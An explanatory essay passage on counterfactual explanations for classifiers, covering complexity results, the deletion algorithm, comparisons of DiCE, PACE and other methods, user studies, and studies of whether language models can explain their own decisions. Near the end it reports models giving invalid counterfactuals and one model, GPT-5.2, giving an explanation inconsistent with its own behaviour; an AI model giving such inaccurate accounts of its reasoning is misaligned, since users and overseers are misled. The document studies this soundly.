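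Suppose the loan classifier first tests for a permanent job and accepts anyone who has one. It then tests for the salary, rejecting anyone without it, and finally for EU citizenship. The second applicant has none of the three. From the citizenship test, she needs one change to be accepted, and from the salary test she needs two. At the job test, she can either remain without a permanent job, which leads to those two changes, or get one and be accepted immediately, so the smallest change is to one feature.

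For neural networks with more than one layer, Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof translates *vertex cover*, a known hard problem, into a network. Suppose a lender requires proof of age (a passport or driving licence), proof of nationality (a passport or birth certificate) and a photograph (a passport or staff card). An applicant who has sent nothing could send the passport alone, or the other three documents. A checklist like this, in which either of two documents satisfies each requirement, could have hundreds of documents and requirements. Finding the fewest documents that satisfy them all is the vertex cover problem. A network with a single hidden layer can represent the checklist, using one hidden unit for each requirement to detect when both documents are missing.

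The problem may be even harder for deeper networks. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, Barceló and colleagues show that it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, when $k$ is small and the weights have few digits.

The smallest change can be easier to find than the smallest reason for the actual decision. For decision trees, finding the fewest features whose values must change to reverse the decision takes polynomial time, but finding the fewest whose values guarantee the decision is NP-complete.

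*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) brings together results for more types of classifier. Some use a general cost function instead of counting the changed features. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

| Classifier | Finding the smallest or cheapest change |
|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial |
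| Decision tree or free binary decision diagram | polynomial |
| Multilayer network with ReLU units | NP-complete |
| Graph neural network | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, with yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons or of decision diagrams | NP-complete |
| Ensemble that adds up the outputs of many decision trees | NP-hard |

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A nearest-neighbours classifier gives an input the most common class among the most similar recorded cases. If its features are numerical, finding the smallest change is NP-complete for L1 distance and polynomial for L2. The table also shows that combining classifiers can make the problem hard even when it is easy for each of them. Even for one perceptron, the problem becomes NP-complete if the new input must also be plausible and a neural network determines plausibility.

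Approximating the answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues consider the formula that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which adds the error in the prediction to a multiple of the distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the minimum, for any polynomial $p$, where $n$ is the size of the model. This holds for tree ensembles, nearest neighbours and even ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

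We can infer little from that result about how many features change. With $m$ yes-or-no features, every successful change alters at least one feature and at most $m$, so it is never more than $m$ times as large as the smallest. The exponential gap must therefore come from the prediction error, that is, from failing to find an input with the requested output. A bank can usually avoid this failure by starting from any accepted applicant in its records.

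These theorems also concern worst cases, and mostly features with a limited set of values, so a particular bank's classifier may be much easier to explain. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop looking for the best counterfactual and aim for one with reasonable properties. Subset-minimality is a good candidate for such a property.

### Why subset-minimal changes are cheaper to find

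In the checklist example, one can find a subset-minimal set of documents by starting with all four and trying to remove each in turn. An extra document never counts against an applicant, so each attempt needs only one query to the classifier, and $n$ documents need at most $n$ queries. Finding a set with the fewest documents, however, is NP-hard.

Artelt and colleagues list the problem as solvable in polynomial time for *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the result. The checklist in the example is monotonic, so this can be true of subset-minimal changes but, unless P = NP, not of count-minimal ones.

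Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding even a subset-minimal change is NP-hard when the classifier can be any logical formula over $n$ yes-or-no features. They also show that such a change can be found with at most $n$ calls to a *SAT solver*, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or establishes that there are none. This bound does not cover count-minimal changes.

The two tasks differ in what each call involves, not in the number of calls. A program could also find a count-minimal change in at most $n$ calls, by calling the solver with $k = 1$, then $k = 2$, and so on. With 60 features and $k = 5$, a single call has to cover about 5.5 million possible sets of features. When the program looks for a subset-minimal change, each call concerns only one set, and that set can only get smaller.

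### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues use this approach to compute a conjunctive explanation, which consists of the changed features, a witness with their new values, and the features that must stay fixed. The algorithm begins with every feature on the list of possible changes and any input that gets a different decision as the witness. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Restore one feature on the list to its original value. Check whether any combination of values for the other listed features still gives a different decision.
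2. If so, take the restored feature off the list and keep the input that the solver found as the new witness. If not, leave the feature on the list.
3. Repeat this for every feature. The features left on the list form a subset-minimal change.
4. Starting from the final witness, let one unchanged feature vary. If the new decision holds whatever value it takes, leave the feature free from then on. Otherwise, it must stay fixed. Repeat this for every unchanged feature.

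In step 4, features that earlier checks freed continue to vary. One pass is enough for the first part because shortening the list can't make a feature restorable if the program couldn't restore it before.

Step 1 has to consider new values for the other features as well as those in the current witness. For example, the earlier classifier accepts an odd number of "yes" features. If an applicant has none and the current witness changes three to "yes", a program that only tried restoring features one at a time would stop there, because restoring any one of them leaves an even number. The algorithm restores the first feature, finds that changing just one of the other two is enough, and ends with a single change.

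For the first loan applicant, an EU citizen with neither the job nor the salary, the run starts from a witness that has both but is not an EU citizen.

| Check | What the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore "no job"; salary and citizenship may change | accepted with the salary and citizenship | job comes off the list |
| Restore "no salary"; only citizenship may change | always rejected | salary stays on the list |
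| Restore "citizen"; only salary may change | accepted with the salary | citizenship comes off the list |
| Keep the new salary and the citizenship; job may vary | always accepted | job is free |
| Keep the new salary; job and citizenship may vary | rejected with neither of them | citizenship must stay fixed |

The program ends up changing the salary and keeping the citizenship fixed. If it had checked the salary before the job, it would have ended up changing only the job, with nothing to keep fixed.

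For the second applicant, the order can also affect how many features change. If the program restores "no job" first, the solver finds that changing the salary and citizenship is enough, so the program takes the job off the list. It then can't remove either of the other two, so it returns a two-feature change, although changing the job alone would have been enough. If it checks the job last, it returns the one-feature change.

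### Optimisation and search

Most programs that generate counterfactuals don't use a solver that can prove an answer is minimal. Methods based on Wachter and colleagues' formula adjust the input numerically to reduce the sum of prediction error and distance. If the model's output changes smoothly, they can use its gradient. They rely on the L1 distance to keep the number of changed features low.

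DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) looks for several different counterfactuals at once. It can generate candidates by random sampling and then move features back towards their original values as long as the decision stays changed. Growing Spheres (Laugel and colleagues, 2017) samples points in rings around the instance, moving outwards until it finds one with a different decision. It then tries to undo as many of the changes as possible.

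*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) measures distance by the number of features changed. It specifies which changes are allowed and uses a logic program to generate every permitted combination. It tests all the single changes first and considers pairs only if none of these flips the decision, so any explanation it returns has the fewest changes that the rules allow.

Iakovets and colleagues tested PACE on the Adult income data, using a small neural network and five features. Age and sex could not change, education could change by one level, weekly working hours could change by up to ten, and occupation could change only in ways listed as plausible. This left about 57 candidates per person, few enough to check every one. PACE counts education and occupation as one feature each, although each one takes up several columns in the network's input.

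PACE found an answer for 24 per cent of 1,000 people, with an average of 1.24 changes. DiCE, which didn't have to follow the rules, found answers for 74 per cent, with an average of 1.95. These averages cover different people, and those whom PACE could help within its narrow rules may have needed fewer changes. In a smaller test, random sampling from the permitted changes succeeded as often as PACE and changed the same number of features on average. Checking every candidate did better than sampling only when Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules and the number of candidates grew into the hundreds.

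### How many features each method changes

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with the other approaches on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. They took up to 200 cases from each, 3,755 predictions in total. For each dataset they trained an ensemble of 50 shallow decision trees per class and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They ran everything on a laptop and allowed five minutes for each formal explanation.

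They first tried to list every closest world, meaning every count-minimal change with all its possible new values. They did this only for the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each numerical feature into a finite number of intervals. The search ran out of time in 428 cases. In the other 3,327, it found 118 closest worlds on average and at most 17,697. It took at least 52 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for one conjunctive explanation.

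They then asked each of the other methods for a single counterfactual and checked it against the classifier.

| Method | Trees: answers found | Trees: mean features changed | Networks: answers found | Networks: mean features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive explanation | 3,755 | 1.97 | 3,755 | 2.06 |
| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 3,755 | 2.08 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 3,692 | 9.84 |
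| Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.59 | 3,357 | 20.12 |

Wachter and colleagues expected their distance measure to produce few changes. An average of 20.6 changes, for cases with about 27 features on average, looks like strong evidence against that expectation.

But the detailed results show that the search often failed to find the smallest L1 distance. In the *promoters* dataset of DNA sequences, the tree ensemble uses only one of the 58 features. Changing any of the other 57 adds to the distance and cannot affect the decision, so the smallest L1 change alters exactly one feature. The search altered 40.7 features on average, probably because it starts from a randomly chosen case that already has the desired class. Such a case may differ from the instance in most features, and a feature counts as unchanged only if the search sets it to exactly the instance's value.

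The figure of 20.6 is therefore good evidence that choosing an L1 distance doesn't by itself produce short explanations. The search also has to reach the minimum, or a later step has to undo the leftover changes. The figure doesn't show how many features the true L1 minimum would change. In the PACE experiment, a simplified version of the same method changed an average of 1.02 features, but it found answers for only 13 per cent of people, and there were only five features to change.

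The methods also had different aims, so the table isn't a fair ranking. DiCE and Growing Spheres include a step to reduce the number of variables changed, but the method of Wachter and colleagues, as run here, does not.

The deletion algorithm does not minimise the number of changed features. DiCE changed fewer features in about 13 per cent of the tree cases and 20 per cent of the network cases, so in those cases the conjunctive explanation was subset-minimal but not count-minimal. The gap was largest for the *promoters* network, where DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the deletion algorithm changed 6.1.

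DiCE's counterfactuals often contain unnecessary changes. For each counterfactual, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the new decision. If this set leaves out a changed feature, restoring that feature's original value would keep the new decision, so the change was unnecessary. This happened for 23 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals on trees and 9 per cent on networks. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, the figures were 99 and 83 per cent. The true rates may be higher, since a different minimal set might have revealed more unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres had lower rates, at 0.7 and 6 per cent, even though it changed more features than DiCE.

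An explanation that changes few features can still require many others to stay fixed. On the networks, a conjunctive explanation changed about two features but required an average of 20.6 others to stay fixed, compared with 8.2 on the trees. In 22 per cent of the network cases, every unchanged feature had to stay fixed, so the guarantee covered only the witness. This is partly because the solver often returns a witness that barely gets the new decision, so a small change to another feature can undo it. Moving the witness further from the boundary, without changing any more features, reduced the average number of fixed features to 19.3. Minimising L1 distance works against this, because it favours inputs that only just cross the boundary.

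The deletion algorithm took 0.3 seconds on average for the networks, with about 53 solver calls per explanation. But these networks have at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, and each call solves a problem that is NP-hard for networks in general. The experiment therefore does not show how long the algorithm would take on a network with millions of parameters.

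## Checking the result against the data and with readers

A program that finds the smallest change shows only that the classifier decides differently on the new input. That input may describe an applicant who could not exist, or one the classifier gets wrong, and readers may learn nothing even from a sensible example. To check for these problems, we need data about real cases and experiments with people, neither of which the classifier can supply.

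### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that resembles real data but is misclassified, such as a picture of a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle. Attackers can find one with the same search that produces counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues call the result of DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name".

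Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they are different things even though one search can find both. Let $y(x)$ be the correct class of an input $x$, as a human expert would judge it. A counterfactual, on his definition, is an input with a different decision at the smallest possible distance from the instance $v$. An adversarial example is an input $a$ that satisfies

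$$d(v, a) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(v), \qquad f(a) \neq y(a)$$

for some chosen distance $\epsilon$. So it has to be close, though not necessarily the closest, and the classifier has to get it wrong. A counterfactual can be right or wrong.

Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that never makes a mistake. We can still search for the picture nearest to a given 3 that the classifier would label as a 9, and we will find one. That picture really does show a 9, so it is no use to an attacker, and the classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

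His loan example shows how the two can coincide. An applicant falsely enters two more pets than she owns, and the bank's program gives her the loan. "If you had had two more pets, you would have got the loan" is then a true counterfactual that changes a single feature, so it is both count-minimal and subset-minimal. This short explanation is useful to an engineer or a regulator because it shows that the classifier uses pets, which it shouldn't. But the applicant would be unwise to get two more pets, since the bank may correct the mistake before she applies again.

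Freiesleben also gives a reason for requiring closeness in an explanation. Suppose a woman would get the loan with a higher salary, and so would a man with that salary and an otherwise identical file. If the bank shows her only the man's case, she will think her sex counted against her, although it made no difference. This is a good objection to using the man's case as an explanation, but meeting it doesn't require a measure of distance. Subset-minimality already excludes that case because changing her salary alone is enough to get her the loan.

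Freiesleben explains why the nearest image with a different label is usually adversarial. A small picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 pixel values, and most such lists don't look like anything. The training pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible lists, and pictures of different digits lie far apart in it. A search that starts from one picture and stops as soon as the label changes will therefore probably stop somewhere the classifier had no examples to learn from. The classifier's labels are unreliable there, although the picture may look ordinary.

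He thinks tables of features cause less trouble because their classifiers cope better with unfamiliar inputs, the variables depend on one another in simpler ways, and programs often add constraints that keep the result near real data. He also thinks that changing few features tends to preserve the dependencies between them. That is doubtful when features are causally linked, as salary and savings are, because changing only one breaks the usual relation.

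Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, do not accept that misclassification separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. They hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the features mean to people. A reader can make sense of "your income would have had to be higher" but not of a list of pixel values. Freiesleben replies that researchers have produced adversarial examples for tables and meaningful counterfactuals for images, so the kind of feature can't be what defines either. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the search methods. They identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how much the methods' results can differ.

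These positions can be reconciled, because whether an input is misclassified depends on the correct answer, which the search does not use. The same search can therefore return a sound counterfactual for one classifier and an adversarial example for another, and the distance measure does not show which is which.

### Many tiny changes or one large one

The nearest input can be useless to a reader in two ways. It may differ from the instance in very many places, each by too little to notice, or in one place by an absurd amount. The usual distances treat these cases very differently. Suppose the digit's pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white.

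| Change to the picture | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The invisible change to all 784 pixels is smaller than the single white dot under L2, but larger under L1 or a count of the changed pixels. Wachter and colleagues criticise research on adversarial attacks because most of it also favours small changes to many variables.

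A limit on the number of changed features therefore prevents the first kind of failure but not the second. Wachter and colleagues themselves cite an attack that alters only one pixel. Similarly, in the loan example, the entry about pets is false but the rest of the form is accurate.

Limiting how many features can change can even make the second kind more likely, because each feature then has to move further. In the law-school experiment by Wachter and colleagues, the search with unscaled L2 distance gave one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 a counterfactual average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and gave another student −1.6. Both counterfactuals also changed the exam score slightly. If the search could have changed only the first student's grades, it would presumably have needed an average above 8.4.

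Limiting each feature to a sensible range would remove the impossible grades but not strange combinations of ordinary values. Both an age of 19 and a doctorate are common among loan applicants, but a bank may never have had a 19-year-old applicant with a doctorate. A program can produce this combination by changing a single feature of a 19-year-old without a doctorate.

### Restricting the set of worlds

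A defender of Lewis can answer that none of this counts against similarity. If the nearest input is unrealistic, it was never a possible world in the relevant sense, and the program should have looked for the nearest input among the realistic ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest as much when they write that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important as being close. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write the idea as a constraint on the search. Leaving out their allowance for errors in the prediction, the program looks for

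$$\min_{x \in P} \; d(v, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \neq f(v)$$

where $P$ is the set of plausible inputs. One can define $P$ as the regions where real cases are common, for instance, or simply as the cases in the training data.

Lewis's account keeps its form here, because his models rank only the worlds that count as possible and a modeller can leave out the implausible ones, but the answers change. Suppose that in the bank's data everyone with a permanent job earns at least 3,000 euros a month and nobody else does. If $P$ contains only inputs that fit this pattern, the first loan applicant can gain the job and the salary only together, so her nearest accepted input now has both. Changing both seemed to be more than she needed when all eight inputs were available, but it is now the smallest change, whether we count the changed features or compare them as sets.

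Restricting the possible worlds also affects which statements are true. On Lewis's rule, a conditional is true whenever no possible world satisfies its "if" clause. With this $P$, it would be true that if the applicant had had the job without the salary, she would have got the loan, and also true that she would have been turned down. But the classifier has a definite output for that input, and an auditor who suspects that it treats unusual applicants unfairly will want to know that output. It seems better to keep every input as a possible world when deciding what is true of the classifier, and to use $P$ only when choosing which true statement to give the applicant.

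The constraint removes candidates and adds none, so the smallest change in $P$ cannot involve fewer features than the smallest change overall. How many more it involves has to be measured. The 2026 experiment by Iakovets and colleagues comes close to measuring this, because PACE searches only the changes that its rules permit, while DiCE does not apply the rules. Only about 4 per cent of DiCE's answers satisfied them, so roughly 31 of the 1,000 people received an answer that both worked and was permitted. PACE gave about 240 people such an answer.

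PACE's answers also changed fewer features on average, but the two averages cover different people, so this doesn't show that plausibility can be achieved without changing more features. The experiment does show lower coverage, since three-quarters of the people got no answer from PACE. To find how many extra features the rules require changing, someone would have to run the same search twice on the same people, once with the rules and once without. The rules are also about which changes are feasible for a person, not whether the resulting person resembles anyone in the data.

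Programs that learn from the data what is plausible also sometimes fail to find a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* cites an earlier test in which Revise, a method that builds counterfactuals with a generative model, failed on 22 per cent of pictures of handwritten digits. It also cites Laugel and colleagues, who found that methods without such a safeguard could produce unrealistic inputs in 30 per cent of cases in some domains.

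### What people learn from small changes

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to generate counterfactual explanations, and they claim that nearly all of them suit human readers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* summarises a survey which found that only 36 of 127 papers included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested one method against another.

Little experimental evidence therefore supports the proposed limits on the number of changed features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, are associated with a limit of about two. They found that many commonly used datasets contain few counterfactuals that are good for explanation, and they proposed reusing the patterns of the good ones to build new ones for other cases. Such a limit is usually defended on the grounds that people can take in a short list of differences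 more easily. This is sensible, but it isn't a reason to prefer two changes to three. Testing that preference would require an experiment that varies the number of changes while keeping the rest of the explanation the same.

Even the general value of counterfactual explanations is uncertain. Warren and colleagues gave people an app that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and those who saw counterfactual explanations understood its predictions better than those who saw causal explanations or none. van der Waa and colleagues tested an app that advised diabetics about insulin, and found that counterfactual explanations did not improve people's knowledge compared with no explanation. Their participants also followed the app's advice when it was wrong.

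Kuhl and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on small changes. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and kept 74 after excluding those who rushed, answered mechanically or failed attention checks. In the game, *Alien Zoo*, players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a good diet makes the pack grow. Players don't know the rule, which is that more of plant 2 helps only with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second of the 12 rounds, players see which diets would have given a better result. Forty players saw the closest better diet, while the other 34 saw only diets from the model's training data, which was the experiment's definition of plausible.

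Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible diets to help more, but found the opposite. In the last two rounds, players who had seen the closest diets had larger packs, by about 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. The difference between the groups over the whole game was not statistically significant, as one would expect if it appeared only as people learned.

Both groups gave the explanations almost the same rating for helpfulness, 3.70 and 3.64. The closest diets helped people play better, but didn't help them identify which plants mattered. Players shown those diets judged 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 3.21 in the other group and 2.5 for someone guessing. The gap between the groups was small enough to be chance.

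The result is weaker evidence against plausibility than it seems. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample of it so that the closest and the plausible diets would differ. A diet missing from the sample was therefore no less natural than one in it, and players who saw "plausible" diets got answers that were further from their own choices but no more realistic. They acknowledge that all diets are equally likely to someone who knows nothing about aliens. The experiment supports the claim that a beginner learns more from a nearby answer than from a distant one. It doesn't separate changing fewer plants from changing each plant by less, so it doesn't settle whether to measure distance by counting the changed features or by adding up the amounts of change.

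*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports a study in which people produced the counterfactuals themselves. In it, 42 computer science students looked at 50 pictures of handwritten digits that a neural network had labelled wrongly. The students saw the wrong label and the right one, and edited the picture with a digital pen and eraser to help the program get it right. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five more people did the same task with 30 quick drawings of objects such as bicycles and pizzas.

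People made much larger edits than three of the four programs in the comparison, including the method of Wachter and colleagues. The fourth program, Revise, made larger edits than people did by L1 distance and about the same by L2. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other participants, but still larger ones than those three programs. People's edits also gave the network higher confidence in the new label. For digits, its confidence averaged 0.94 on human edits and 0.62 on those made by Wachter and colleagues' method. When the network misclassified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels in ways nobody could see.

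For each picture, the researchers averaged everyone's edits into one before measuring its distance from the original. The distance to an average is never greater than the average of the distances, so this step can only have made the human edits look smaller. It therefore doesn't undermine the finding that people edit the digits more than the programs do. The experiment with drawings had only five participants, so it is a pilot.

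It is less clear what the finding means for explanations. The students couldn't query the network, so they didn't know how small an edit would have been enough. Someone who has to get the right label without testing should make a larger edit to leave a margin. The students were also making corrections, and the edits people want to read may differ from the ones they would make. The rotor blades cover many pixels but are a single change to a helicopter, and the researchers describe people as changing a small number of meaningful parts. If we count parts instead of pixels, these people changed few things by a large amount, which fits a limit on the number of features.

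One experiment favours the closest answers, while the other shows people moving well past them. Results from Forster and colleagues lean the same way as the second, since people rated counterfactuals from their method as more realistic, typical and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. The type of data may account for the conflict between the two experiments. A small change is easy to see and describe in a table with five numbers, but may be hard to see or describe in a picture. Prior knowledge could explain the conflict just as well, because people already know what a 5 looks like but not what aliens eat. The tasks also differ, as the aliens' keepers were learning a rule by trial and error and the students were correcting mistakes. Because the two experiments differ in all three ways, their results can't show which difference matters.

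### Asking a language model about its own decisions

A language model can serve as a classifier if someone describes a case to it and asks for a yes or a no. Unlike a bank's credit model, it can also answer when the user asks what would have had to be different to change the result. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are correct and whether the changes they describe are small.

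They gave seven models simple tasks, such as using a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it would sell for more than 1.5 million dollars. Each task had so few possible inputs that the researchers could test the model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual. They measured distance with *Gower's distance*, which expresses each numerical change as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares over the features, so that inputs at opposite extremes of every feature are 1 apart. A counterfactual was *valid* if the model changed its decision when given the new input in a fresh conversation. *Excess distance* is how much further a valid counterfactual was from the original input than the nearest one.

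When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed the input far more than necessary. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the test.

| Task | Features | Possible inputs | Excess distance | Exactly minimal | Exactly minimal when asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 1,920 | 0.16 | 4% | 26% |
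| House prices | 4 | 1,600 | 0.42 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 4 | 1,936 | 0.50 | 0% | 18% |

When asked what would have made a house expensive, o3 gave the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of its answers. Such an answer is correct but nearly useless, because it would be correct under almost any rule for pricing houses.

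Asking the models for the smallest change made most of their answers invalid. The valid answers were now very close to the minimum, with an excess distance of 0.01 or 0.02 for o3. On the income task, the average share of valid answers across the seven models fell from 97 to 36 per cent. A person who acted on one of these answers would usually find that the decision stayed the same.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. One model's results followed the same pattern with three other distance measures, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, so the choice of measure made little difference. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because o3 always picked the nearest of four inputs correctly. When the researchers reworded the task in 50 ways for one model, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so the boundary between yes and no wasn't simply unstable.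 The models seem to fail because they don't work out what they themselves would decide. In 30 samples, one model's written reasoning never included an attempt to do so, and it often treated the decision as some other system's. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised that model's share of valid counterfactuals only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Gower's distance doesn't count changed features, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models can keep an explanation short. But an answer that moves all four features to their extremes fails whether it is judged by Gower's distance or by the number of features changed.

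In a later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classification would change. Larger models did better on this half of the problem, with the share of edits that changed the classification rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text.

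This experiment and the 2025 one, in which more capable models did no better, measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Nobody can list every possible film review, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how much of the text stayed the same, which they say doesn't establish a true minimum. In a 500-word review, an edit that replaces 25 words leaves about 95 per cent of the text in place, even if replacing one word would have been enough. Their data also showed the same conflict between keeping edits small and making them valid. When they had the model first name the words behind its decision and then change those, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the decision.

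Newer models still mispredict how changes proposed by someone else will affect their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school mathematics problem, and both correctly answered 623. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. Asked beforehand whether the addition would change their answer, both answered no. After the researchers adjusted for how often each model's answers change, some smaller models among the 18 tested predicted the effects of such edits better than several of the strongest. Without that adjustment, a model whose answers change 5 per cent of the time could score 95 per cent by always answering no.

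Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for correctly predicting their own behaviour. This training improved the overall scores of three families of open models and helped somewhat on tasks outside the training. Zeng and colleagues caution that the models may have learned how language models generally behave, without gaining any special access to their own workings.

There is better news about explanations in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer to predict its decision on a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real records, on subjects such as heart disease and income, and differed in at most two features. Other language models played the observer, first without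 the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same decision from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't, which the training results of Zeng and colleagues left in doubt.

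These findings are compatible with the failures of 2025 because the tasks differ. An explanation can improve someone's guesses about nearby cases by showing which features matter, whereas a minimal counterfactual has to give the exact point at which the decision changes. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the prose explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

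If anyone can query the classifier, a simple remedy is to search for the minimal counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues found the true ones by running the model on every input, at most 1,936, and a search program can find them for larger tasks without trying every input. The language model can still put the result into words, but a user should take the changed values from the search, or at least run the model on them once before relying on the language model's answer.
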